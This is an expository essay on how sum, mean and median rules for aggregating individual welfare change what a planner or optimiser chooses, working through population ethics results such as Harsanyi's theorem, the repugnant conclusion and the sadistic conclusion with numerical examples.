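# Sum, Mean or Median: How the Way Individual Welfare Is Aggregated Changes What an Optimiser Does

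## Turning individual scores into one objective

An aggregation rule is a function that takes a score for each member of a population and returns one number. Each score represents one individual's welfare, such as how happy or healthy a person is, or how well their whole life goes. Governments use these rules to compare policies, and philosophers use them to ask which of two possible populations is better. Most of the theory comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many individual evaluations into one collective ranking, and population ethics, which deals with choices that also change how many people exist and who they are.

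The most familiar rules are the sum, the mean and the median. The sum adds all the scores. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people. The median is the middle score when the scores are listed in order, or the midpoint of the two middle scores if the number of people is even. If five people have scores of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the sum is 30, the mean is 6 and the median is 5.

In moral philosophy, classical or "total" utilitarianism uses the sum of individual welfare, and average utilitarianism uses the mean. Philosophers have paid far less attention to the median. Wolff found no earlier discussion of a median version and worked one out in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism*. On that version, the best outcome is the one whose middle person is happiest, and the middle person may be a different individual in each outcome.

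### Why an optimiser needs a single number

An optimiser is any agent, human or machine, that picks the available option with the highest aggregate number. Few real options are better for everyone, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from electricity grids. A group of households and firms generate more power than their local network can carry, so the operator has to refuse some of it. One rule minimises the total refused, which suits a mandate to maximise renewable generation. Another minimises the largest individual cut, which treats the grid as a public good with equal access. A third maximises the sum of the logarithms of the power accepted from each producer. Because the logarithm falls without limit as the accepted power nears zero, this rule never shuts any producer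 out completely, which helps protect investment. All three rules have a claim to be fair, and someone has to choose one before an automated controller can act.

Could the operator avoid a formula and simply rank the options by judgement? A theorem from social choice, which Hall and colleagues restate for engineers, limits how much that would change. Suppose there are at least three options and the operator can rank them consistently whatever scores people turn out to have. "Consistently" means that any two options are comparable, and that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Add three conditions:

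- If everyone is better off in x than in y, x ranks higher.
- The ranking of x against y depends only on how people fare in x and y, and not on their scores in some third option.
- The ranking is robust to small errors in the scores.

Any ranking that meets all of these conditions is equivalent to maximising some continuous function of the individual scores. So the planner who ranks by judgement is using an aggregation rule, even if nobody has written it down.

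The theorem does not specify the form of the function. For a given set of people, the sum, the mean and the median all satisfy the conditions, but some popular measures do not. Hall and colleagues consider two people who bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision and 3 and 3 under another. By the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, the second decision is better, even though it leaves both people worse off.

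### What each rule has to know about people

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow started with less information, only each person's own ranking of the options. He proved that no method of combining such rankings meets a short list of modest requirements. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, describes the most influential diagnosis, Amartya Sen's, which is that rankings hold too little information because they cannot show how much a person gains or whether one person is better off than another. Scores can show both, but no unique number represents a person's welfare, just as no unique number represents an object's mass, which can be given in kilograms or grams. The usual way to test what information a rule needs is therefore to transform the scores and check whether the rule still ranks the options the same way.

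In a second option, the same five people as above score 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The sum is higher in the first option, 30 against 29, but the median is higher in the second, 6 against 5. If every score is replaced by its square root, everyone who was better off than someone else still is, both within each option and between the two. The median is still higher in the second option, but now the sum is too, at about 12.0 against 11.8.

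The median needs only comparisons of who is better off. Wolff counts this as one of its advantages, since he thinks nobody has yet given a convincing method for measuring *how much* better off one person is than another. With an even number of people, however, the median is the midpoint of the two middle scores, which depends on the distance between them. Middle scores of 0 and 9 have a higher midpoint than middle scores of 4 and 4, but taking square roots of the scores reverses the order. A planner who knows only who is better off must use an odd number of people, or always take the lower (or always the upper) of the two middle scores.

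The sum and the mean require common units, so that a one-point gain is the same size for everybody. Suppose the person who scores 2 reports her welfare in units half as large, so that all her scores double. Each real improvement in her life now adds twice as much to the sum, and an optimiser will favour her only because of her choice of scale. Adding a constant to all her scores doesn't change how the options rank while the population stays the same, because it raises the sum of every option equally. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) therefore requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, but not levels.

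Economists have long disagreed about whether different people's utilities can be compared, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people's utilities can be meaningfully compared and summed. In practice, people often sum scores before addressing this question. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) warn that engineers who sum costs across users assume that one user's cost is commensurate with another's. They list long waits for ride-hailing passengers in remote areas among the unintended results. One attempted solution is to rescale everyone's scores to a common range.

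Shilov and colleagues also match aggregation rules to kinds of welfare information. If everyone's welfare is measured in common units, the rule is a sum, possibly with a weight on each person, and the weights are equal if the rule must treat everyone alike. If the information consists of comparisons of better and worse, they arrive at a rule that depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person. That result depends on an extra equity argument. Without it, the median also qualifies, at least when the number of people is odd.

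### When the population can change

When the same people exist in every option, the sum and the mean rank the options in the same order. The mean is the sum divided by n, the number of people, and dividing every option's sum by the same positive n does not change their order. If one option gives our five people a sum of 31 and another a sum of 30, the means are 6.2 and 6. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that someone who has decided that welfare should be added up in ordinary cases has not yet chosen between the total and the average, because both fit those cases.

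The disagreement appears when n varies. If a sixth person joins with a score of 3 and the other five scores stay the same, the sum rises from 30 to 33, but the mean falls from 6 to 5.5 and the median falls from 5 to 4.5.

Once a person can be added, the sum also needs a zero point, a score that marks a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If we subtract 5 from every score, the original five become −3, −1, 0, 4 and 5, which sum to 5. The newcomer, now at −2, lowers the sum to 3, although the same life raised the sum on the original scale. The mean and median do not depend on the zero point in this way, and the mean falls by half a point on both scales. But the mean now needs comparable levels as well as comparable units. If the newcomer's own scale ran four points higher, she would enter the original scale at 7 instead of 3 and the mean would rise.

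Blackorby and colleagues report a result that shows how much the choice of rule depends on the zero point. If all scores lie on one common scale, with comparable levels and differences but no meaningful zero, then given some further conditions the mean is the only rule left. No rule is left if one also requires separability, the condition that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better, and requires it to hold when the options differ in population size. They avoid this problem by fixing the scale by convention, with a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1. Nebel objects that it is unclear how such a convention differs from assuming that welfare has a richer scale, or what would justify it. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because anyone who maximises a sum over a changing population has already judged which lives are worth living.

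The critical level is the score at which adding one person leaves the aggregate unchanged. For the sum it is zero. For the mean it is the current mean, as Greaves and Blackorby et al. point out, so it changes whenever existing people's lives get better or worse. For the median of our five people it is 5, the current median, since a sixth person at 5 makes both middle scores 5.

### Two questions for every rule

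An optimiser's behaviour under a rule depends largely on whose scores it can raise to increase the objective, and on when adding or removing a person would increase it. The answers are quite different between rules, even in the running example.

| | Sum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| One more point for the person at 2 | 31 | 6.2 | 5 |
| One more point for the person at 5 | 31 | 6.2 | 6 |
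| A sixth person at 3 | 33 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| A sixth person at 8 | 38 | 6.33 | 6.5 |
| Critical level | 0 | 6 | 5 |

An extra point raises the sum or the mean by the same amount whoever receives it. It can raise the median if it goes to someone in the middle, but not if it goes to someone at the bottom. The objectives also differ in their critical level, the score above which adding a person counts as an improvement. The sum's critical level is low, which can lead to the "repugnant conclusion", where a vast population with lives barely worth living ranks above a smaller and happier one. The mean and the median have higher critical levels, so an optimiser can sometimes raise them by removing low scorers.

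Whether it can pay depends on who is in the calculation, and there are three main ways of counting:

- A living-only count includes only those alive at the moment of measurement, so the dead drop out.
- A lifetime count includes everyone who ever lives, each with the welfare of the whole life.
- A fixed roster is a list of people drawn up at the start, all of whom stay in the calculation whatever happens to them.

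If the person with a score of 2 dies, a count of only the living drops her low score. A lifetime count still includes her, scored by what her shortened life was worth, and would leave her out only if she had never been born. A fixed roster also includes her, but it excludes anyone added later.

Philosophers who write about population mostly use the lifetime count. Greaves defines the states of affairs she compares as timeless, covering the whole history of the universe. Some views come closer to a roster. Presentism counts only people who exist now, and necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whichever option the agent takes. Greaves finds both deeply implausible. She objects that presentism would rank two futures as equally good if they had the same number of people, none of them alive today, even if those people were blissful in one future and in torment in the other.

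### Rules without constraints

It is easiest to see what a rule rewards when an optimiser pursues it without constraints, but hardly any moral theory recommends doing that. Greaves notes that theories which are not purely about outcomes may add side-constraints, such as rights that no amount of good may override, and may leave individuals some freedom to pursue their own projects. Constraints can also apply before the options are ranked. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) allow that options violating legal or human rights may already have been excluded. A theory with either kind of constraint can include the mean and still forbid killing the unhappy, so a bad incentive in a rule is not enough to refute a theory that contains it.

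It still counts against the rule. A constraint rules out certain acts but doesn't change the ranking of the rest. Greaves argues that no plausible theory has constraints so severe that overall good stops mattering. Her examples of choices that affect who is born include whether to give scarce life-saving treatment to the young or the old and whether to fund condom distribution in poor countries. A planner who would never violate anyone's rights still has to make choices like these, and the aggregation rule will often determine the outcome.

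## Maximising the sum

With a fixed population, an optimiser that maximises the sum puts money, medicine and time wherever they add the most points, regardless of who gains them. In the running example, it would choose a treatment that adds 1.1 points for the person at 10 over one that adds 1 point for the person at 2. How well low scorers do therefore depends on how efficiently they turn resources into welfare.

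### Who gets the next unit

Extra resources usually do less for people who already have a lot. Suppose anyone who consumes c units has a welfare score of √c. If two people share 100 units equally, each scores about 7.1 and the sum is 14.1. An 80–20 split gives a sum of 13.4, and giving everything to one person gives 10. Greaves explains in *Optimum population size* that an equal split gives the largest sum whenever returns diminish and people are alike, because moving a small amount from a richer person to a poorer one adds more to the sum than it removes. Under these conditions, a planner who cares only about the sum will redistribute a great deal.

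With constant returns, the planner gives everything to the person who gains most from each unit. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Alice, who gets 1 point from each kilogram of some good, and Bob, who gets 2. The sum is highest if Bob has every kilogram. The post argues that this is not a good objection to maximising the sum, because real people have diminishing returns, so the sum is highest when they share the good.

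That answers only part of the objection, since people also differ in how much they get out of the same amount. If Alice's score is √c and Bob's is 2√c, the sum peaks when the last unit adds as much to her score as to his. Alice then has 20 of the 100 units and Bob has 80, and their scores are 4.5 and 17.9. An equal split would give them 7.1 and 14.1, and equal scores would require giving Alice 80 units and Bob 20. If Alice gets half as much welfare as Bob from any given amount because of a disability, the planner adds to her disadvantage by giving her a quarter as much as him.

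In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case of this, the "utility monster", which gains enormously more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A planner that maximises the sum has to give the monster nearly everything. If a being with a score of 100√c lives among 99 ordinary people with scores of √c, the sum is highest when the being has 99 of the 100 units. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that the example misleads us because nobody can conceive of a life millions of times better than a well-off person's. But the being in this model has only a hundredfold advantage, and Bob gets most of the resources with a twofold one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds might one day turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. A more ordinary version of the problem arises if the planner relies on people's own reports,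 because anyone who exaggerates their gains will receive more. Limiting everyone's scores to a common range would curb both problems.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The classical utilitarians said very little about why scores should be added instead of combined in some other way. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum up the effects on each person without defending the summing, and that John Stuart Mill was not even explicit about it. John Harsanyi offered a defence in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises:

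- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory. That is, one can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the better lottery for that person is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
- The planner's overall ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility theory.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

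From these it follows that the planner's ranking maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

in which every weight a can be positive.

An example shows why the premises are so restrictive. Suppose option X gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob 0, Y gives Alice 0 and Bob 10, and Z gives each of them 5. A coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third premise then implies that the toss and Z are equally good overall, and the second implies that the toss is worth the average of X and Y. Z must therefore be worth that average too. If the planner thinks X and Y equally good, the planner cannot prefer Z to either of them for spreading utility evenly. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of options, and only weighted sums satisfy the premises.

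Egalitarians, who think equality valuable in itself, will reject the third premise, and Greaves accepts that they have a principled reason to do so, at least when it is applied to lotteries. *Total utilitarianism is fine* defends the premise by arguing that a planner shouldn't be more cautious than the people affected, so if Alice and Bob are both happy to take the toss, the planner shouldn't object. This is a good answer to a planner who dislikes risk, but a poor one to an egalitarian, who objects because the toss is certain to leave either Alice or Bob with nothing.

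Even if we accept all three premises, they give only a weighted sum, and Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the weights need not be equal. The weights also mean little on their own. If we double all of Alice's utilities, they still rank every lottery as before, and we can keep the same overall ranking by halving her weight. Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's scale so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice. His other theorem, about an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, gives an average with equal weights, but the same rescaling can make those weights unequal.

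Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether these utilities measure welfare at all. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her utilities must rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. That may be because the second $500 would do less for her, or only because she dislikes risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" were too vague to pick out one numerical scale, so he could reasonably settle on this one. But her defence concerns the scale within each person's life and explicitly leaves aside comparisons between people, so a planner cannot use it to judge whether Bob's gain is bigger than Alice's loss.

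The theorem also depends on agreement about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider two people who have different utilities and disagree about how likely events are. If the two rank at least one pair of options the same way, no overall ranking can both follow expected utility theory and respect their unanimous preferences. A planner who applies the theorem to something like flood defences, where people disagree about the risk, has to overrule somebody's beliefs.

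The theorem assumes a fixed population, so it supports the mean as much as the sum. It also cannot set a zero point, since adding 7 to all of Alice's utilities changes only the constant b.

### How many people 100 units should support

Adding anyone with a score above zero raises the sum. Twenty newcomers at score 1 raise the running example's sum from 30 to 50, while the mean falls from 6 to 2. The sum can rise even if the newcomers make the original five worse off. If their arrival lowers each of the original five scores by 3, to −1, 1, 2, 6 and 7, the sum is still 35.

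Suppose a planner divides 100 units of a resource equally among n people and can choose n. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies choices of this kind, called pure population problems. Let a person with a share of c units have a score of √c − a, where a score of zero represents a neutral life. A person then needs a² units to reach zero.

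Since c = 100/n, the sum is

n(√(100/n) − a) = 10√n − an.

The sum's slope in n is 5/√n − a, which is zero when √n = 5/a. The sum is therefore largest with a population of 25/a², where each person's share is 4a² and each person's score is 2a − a = a. Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 changes this population from 25 people at score 1 to 2,500 people at score 0.1.

| People | Share each | Score if a = 1 | Sum if a = 1 | Score if a = 0.1 | Sum if a = 0.1 |
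|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | **25** | 1.9 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | −0.8 | −2,000 | 0.1 | **250** |

A newcomer adds her own score to the sum, but her share has to come from everyone else. If w(c) is the score from a share of c and w′(c) is the rate at which the score rises with the share, the others lose about c·w′(c) in total. The population stops growing when the gain equals the loss, at w(c) = c·w′(c). Greaves gives this general condition in *Optimum population size*, and adds that the best share is unlikely to be more than a few times the share at which life is neutral. The multiple is exactly four in the square-root model and about 2.7 with a logarithmic curve. It is much larger only if the curve is close to a straight line. For example, it is about 13 if the score is c^0.9 −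 a.

The optimum score also does not improve as society gets richer, because the planner uses all of any increase in resources to create more people. With 200 units and a = 1, the planner creates 50 people at score 1, and with 1,000 units, 250 people at score 1. Blackorby and colleagues treat this kind of proportional growth as a plausible property, since the resource represents how many people the environment can carry.

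Greaves extends the model to include what people produce. Each newcomer's output reduces what the others lose, so the planner keeps adding people for longer and the optimum score falls. If each newcomer produces half of what she consumes, the square-root model settles at a score of a/3 instead of a.

Maximising the sum can favour a smaller population today when a resource runs out with use. Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, find that if a planner discounts the future only slightly, giving more weight to population size can reduce the optimal population today. People alive now use up what later people would need, and a planner who cares about numbers counts those later people too.

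### The repugnant conclusion

Maximising the sum implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, best known from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. However large and happy a population is, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. Ten billion people at score 100 have a sum of one trillion, and so do ten trillion people at score 0.1, so adding one more person at 0.1 gives the larger population the higher sum.

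Parfit's claim is about all the populations we can imagine, including ones nobody could create. Greaves distinguishes this theoretical conclusion from a practical one, following Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). The practical conclusion would be that, for any population we could create, we could also create a better one whose members' welfare is as close to zero as you like. Greaves argues that the sum doesn't imply this unless welfare depends on population in quite unusual ways.

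The resource model partly supports this. With a = 1, the best feasible population is 25 people at score 1, so the planner never gets close to zero. But this is only because a barely good life takes substantial resources to sustain. With a = 0.1, the planner could support 25 people at 1.9 but chooses 2,500 at 0.1. Halving a quadruples the best population and halves everyone's score. A technology that reduced the resources needed to sustain a barely good life would therefore make the planner's ideal society more like the one Parfit found repugnant. If such a life needed no resources, there would be no best population size, because adding people would always increase the sum.

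A planner can accept the repugnant conclusion without doing any of this. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, another LessWrong post, suggests multiplying the mean by the logarithm of the population. Because the logarithm rises without limit, a big enough population at 0.1 still beats any happy one. Yet with 100 units to divide, this rule picks five people at about 3.5 when a = 1, and seven people at about 3.7 when a = 0.1. Under the plain sum, doubling the population makes up for halving everyone's score, while under the logarithmic rule it usually takes far more people than that. The world fills with people near zero because the plain sum trades welfare for numbers at that rate and because lives need few resources.

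### Replacing the people who already exist

Thirty-one people at score 1 have a sum of 31, one more than the original five. Replacing the five with the thirty-one would raise the sum, although every newcomer would be worse off than any of the people replaced. According to the replacement argument, maximising the sum therefore seems to make people interchangeable, and to recommend killing them whenever their successors would have a higher sum.

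Counting whole lives, so that the dead remain in the calculation, helps only a little, and less as people age. If the five have already had half of their lifetime welfare, killing them removes 15 points from the sum, and sixteen newcomers at score 1 are enough to make up for it. Counting only a fixed set of people does block the argument, since the newcomers no longer count, but then the planner has no reason to care about future people.

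In the comments on *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, a critic argues that when resources are limited, someone who wants to maximise the sum should wish to replace people who are bad at turning resources into happiness. Suppose one of the 25 people in the model scores 0.9√c − 1, where c is her share of resources. With her 4 units she scores 0.8, while an ordinary person would score 1 with the same share, so replacing her would add 0.2 to the sum.

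A defender of this approach replies that creating the new person and sparing the old one would be better still, so maximising the sum is never a reason for the killing itself. That is true when adding another person would raise the sum. With 25 people and 100 units it no longer does, so the newcomer is worth creating only if somebody else gives up a share.

The defender's other replies concern side effects. A death deprives people of a parent, a friend or a colleague, and a known policy of replacement would make everyone live in fear. These losses would easily exceed 0.2 in any society we know. The critic answers that a consistent maximiser would then want to change society until deaths caused less grief and fear, and worries that copies of digital minds could make replacement easy. The critic's answer seems stronger. Grief and fear count against replacement, but they're harms to other people,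 and most of us think killing someone also wrongs *her*, beyond depriving her of future welfare. A side-constraint against killing can account for this, though it has to come from outside the sum.

### Moving the zero point

All of these results depend on where zero is set. If the planner decides that a life scored at 2 is neutral, creating the twenty newcomers lowers the sum by 20 points instead of raising it by 20. The thirty-one replacements then have a sum of −31, compared with 20 for the original five.

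The constant a plays the same role in the resource model. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cuts the best population from 2,500 to 25. Two planners who use these different values may agree on every fact about how people live on a share of 0.04 units, yet the planner who sets a at 0.1 assigns those 2,500 lives a total welfare of 250, while the planner who sets it at 1 assigns them −2,000.

The sum gives the intended answer only if a neutral life scores exactly zero, and it's easy to get this wrong. Blackorby and colleagues note that the economist Partha Dasgupta represents neutrality by a negative number, and that a classical utilitarian should then no longer maximise total utility. Similarly, adding up answers from a 0-to-10 survey treats every life above 0 as worth creating. Requiring newcomers to clear a critical level above zero has the same effect on the best population size as raising *a*.

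### Accepting the conclusion

Many defenders of the sum accept the repugnant conclusion. Huemer gives the most thorough case for doing so, and his main argument compares three worlds:

- In A, one million people have a score of 100.
- In A+, the same million people have a score of 101, and another 99 million people have a score of 1.
- In Z, all 100 million people from A+ have a score of 3.

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains a point and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same people, a higher sum and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. The same argument with other numbers leads to any version of the repugnant conclusion.

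Most critics attack the step from A to A+, in which the mean falls from 100 to 2. Huemer answers that everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer A+. The original million are better off in it, and the others would rather live at score 1 than not live at all. Even if we exclude the others, on the grounds that people who never exist miss nothing, the original million still gain.

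If only people who exist in both worlds matter, A+ beats A and Z beats A+, but A beats Z, because the original million fall from 100 to 3. Some philosophers accept such a cycle, but an optimiser as defined here cannot, because it assigns one number to each option and numbers never form a cycle. Huemer's argument is therefore harder for a planner to escape than for a philosopher, since a planner who wants to avoid Z must give it a lower number than A, and so must reject either the step from A to A+ or the step from A+ to Z.

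Huemer also offers reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. We may be judging by which world we would prefer to live in, and so ignoring how many people get to live. We can't picture large numbers, so a million people and a hundred million feel much the same. We are bad at seeing how small amounts accumulate. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. And we may confuse a life that is slightly good with one that is slightly bad.

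These suggestions are plausible but incomplete. Many people would still choose to create five people with scores of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 over thirty-one people at score 1, even though anyone can picture thirty-one people. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about replacing a single person, which involves no large numbers. The remaining worry, that we are choosing the world we would like to live in, is harder to rule out.

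The difficulty of judging slightly good lives is also a problem for maximising the sum. Huemer thinks we can easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. If a planner makes that mistake about the twenty newcomers, the total is wrong by 60 points, twice the sum for the original five. If this bias is a reason to doubt our intuitions about Z, it is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that creating Z would be an improvement.

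Huemer also argues from the way we talk about children. Jon and Mary have two children, and a third would make the two of them slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have a third. They have Sally anyway, and she has a good life. Twenty years later, it would be outrageous for the friend to say it would have been better if Sally had never been born, although this is the same judgement in the past tense. Huemer concludes that we undervalue people who don't exist yet. The case supports counting Sally's welfare, but her life is well worth living, so the case is little help in judging lives that are barely worth living.

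A less ambitious defence is that other theories share the problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, agree that the conclusion seems unacceptable, but note that it troubles many moral theories besides total utilitarianism, and that theories which avoid it tend to have other very counterintuitive consequences. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further and argue that no plausible theory can avoid every form of the conclusion, not even the theories that philosophers usually credit with avoiding it. If they are right, the conclusion gives us no reason to prefer another rule to the sum.

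Budolfson and Spears also think the choice of rule matters much less in practice than philosophers suppose. Their main example is climate policy. Even if birth and death rates had immediately reached the level that just replaces each generation, which no government could bring about, the population in 2050 would be about 9 billion instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower. Cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible looks right on any plausible view of population, so a government can act without first choosing between the sum and the mean.

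This is convincing for climate policy, where governments can change the population only slightly in the time available. But the agreement comes from the narrow range of options. In the resource model, where the planner can choose any population size, maximising the sum leads to 25 people or 2,500, depending on how much of the resource a neutral life requires, while maximising the mean leads to one person in both cases.

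## Maximising the mean

Dividing the sum by the number of people removes the reward for population size alone. The thirty-one people at score 1 have a higher sum than the original five, but their mean is 1, compared with 6 for the five. Adding an exact copy of every person would double the sum but leave the mean unchanged.

If n people have a mean score of m and another person joins with score w, the mean changes by (w − m)/(n + 1). The change is zero at the critical level, where w equals m, and it shrinks as the population grows. Adding a person at 12 to the five people raises the mean from 6 to 7, but adding the same person to 599 people with a mean of 6 raises it only to 6.01.

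### Quality without quantity

The mean appeals to people who care how well a population lives but not how large it is. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, points out that a huge sum may come from flourishing people or from a vast number of lives barely worth living, whereas a high mean indicates that the population is generally doing well. Grill adds that we hope people born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be a great many of them.

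An online discussion, *Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, offers a more self-interested argument. World A has a million people with a mean of 10, and world B has 100 people with a mean of 11. If you had to enter one of them as a randomly chosen citizen, you would pick B. One participant replies that you should also be unsure whether you exist. A has 10,000 times as many places, so if your chance of existing in B is p, your chance in A is 10,000p. If not existing counts as zero, your expected score is 11p in B and 100,000p in A. The thought experiment therefore can't decide between the sum and the mean, because the result depends on whether you are guaranteed a place, and someone who already favours either rule will choose the setup that supports it.

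Because the mean ignores population size, a planner who maximises it can pass up large gains in total welfare. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) imagine ten billion people at score 1. A planner can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. A planner who maximises the sum prefers the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. One who maximises the mean always prefers the first, because the second keeps the mean below 1.5 however many people it adds.

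Stroppa shows in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that, under the mean, any population is worse than some population of one sufficiently happy person. The same is true under the sum, but that person's welfare must then exceed the other population's total. To outrank ten billion people at 100 each, she would need more than a trillion points under the sum, while 101 is enough under the mean. Parfit's complaint that nobody can conceive of a utility monster's life does not apply to the mean, because a life at 101 is hardly different from a life at 100.

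Grill is willing to accept this. A world with one inhabitant would lack culture and diversity, and we may be mistaking the loss of those things for a loss of welfare. As a test, Grill suggests imagining extra people whose lives exactly copy existing ones and so add nothing new to culture. If the copies seem less valuable than ordinary new people, then part of what we value in a large population is something other than welfare. That may explain some of our reluctance, but few people comparing a billion excellent lives with one slightly better life would say that the second world lacks only culture.

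### Removing people below the mean

If the mean counts only living people, removing someone at score w from a population of n people with mean m raises the mean by (m − w)/(n − 1). In the running example, removing the person at 2 raises the mean from 6 to 7.

A planner could also reach a mean of 7 by helping her, but would have to raise her score from 2 to 7. Removing anyone has the same effect on the mean as raising that person's score to the mean of everyone else's. So the worse off someone is, the more help it takes to match the effect of removing them, and an optimiser will choose whichever is easier.

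Removal also creates new targets. Suppose the optimiser removes everyone below the mean, recalculates, and repeats.

| People still counted | Mean | Below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 9, 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

The person at 9 starts well above the mean and falls below it only because the people with lower scores have gone. The process stops when everyone left has the same score. By then the mean has risen by four points, although nobody's life has improved.

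Grill quotes Thomas Hurka, who concluded in 1982 that averaging happiness would require us to kill people whose future happiness will be below average. Killing usually harms other people as well, and a defender of the mean could point to those harms, so Grill prefers to leave killing out and object that an early death would be an improvement in itself. Institutions can also remove people from an average without harming them physically, as when a school excludes weak pupils.

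### Keeping the dead in the average

The standard reply is to average welfare over whole lives and keep the dead in the count. Suppose a woman has had 4 units of welfare so far and would reach 7 if she lived out her life, and four other people have lifetime scores of 8. If she lives, the mean is 7.8. If someone kills her, she stays in the average at 4 and the mean is 7.2. If only the living were counted, the mean after her death would be 8.

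Grill thinks this answers the objection. The exceptions are people for whom every further period of life would be bad overall, since an early death would raise their lifetime score. Grill finds it intuitive that death would be better in such cases, but stresses that this does not mean anyone should bring it about.

The reply works because a death does not change the number of people who have ever lived. With that number fixed, the mean ranks the woman's death exactly as the sum would, so it shares the sum's weaknesses. If killing her freed resources worth more than 3 points to the other four, both would rise. The lifetime count removes the extra incentive to get rid of low scorers, but an optimiser would still trade one person's life for larger gains elsewhere.

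It also protects people only if the optimiser uses it. A government that tracks average life satisfaction surveys only living people, so its figure rises when its least satisfied citizens die. Philosophers can answer the objection by specifying whose lives they mean to average, but that doesn't change a statistic that already counts only the living.

### Births below the mean

The lifetime count does not help people who have yet to be born. Adding a child with a lifetime score of 5 would lower the running example's mean from 6 to 5.83. Yet the child's life would be well worth living on the original scale, where zero marks a neutral life, and as good as the life of one of the five people already there.

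The principle at stake here, which Greaves calls the Mere Addition Principle, is that adding people with lives worth living never makes things worse if everyone else stays exactly as well off. Many philosophers reject it on reflection, but Greaves finds it puzzling that extra people who are glad to be alive and hurt nobody could make a world worse.

Some participants in *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* take the mean to imply that a below-average life is not worth living. One of them complains that the rule automatically classes half of all lives as bad. The figure of half is wrong, since a single very high score can put everybody else below the mean. As another participant points out, "bad" is also wrong, because a life can be delightful for the person who lives it and still lower the average. A defender of the mean can therefore tell the child at 5 that her life is good, but must add that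 the world would have been better without it.

For a planner, this problem matters more than the objection about killing, because discouraging births is legal and common. A health ministry that maximises the mean when deciding where to promote contraception has a reason to concentrate on families whose children would be happy but less happy than average, even if those families would welcome more children.

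### The sadistic conclusion

Suppose ten people each have a score of 10, and a planner must choose between two policies that add people. The first adds one person with a score of −10, whose life is full of suffering. The second adds ten people, each with a score of 5.

| | People | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Add one person at −10 | 11 | 90 | 8.18 |
| Add ten people at 5 | 20 | 150 | 7.5 |

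The mean is higher with the one miserable person than with the ten who have good lives. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, meaning that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. It happens because anyone below the mean lowers it, and many small shortfalls can outweigh one large one. The person at −10 falls 20 points short of the original mean, while the ten people at 5 fall short by a total of 50. Even six people at 5 would bring the mean down to about 8.13, which is lower than the mean with the one miserable person.

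An optimiser would add nobody if it could, because both policies lower the mean. But real policies often affect births as a side effect, so a planner may have to choose between options that each add people whose welfare is below the mean.

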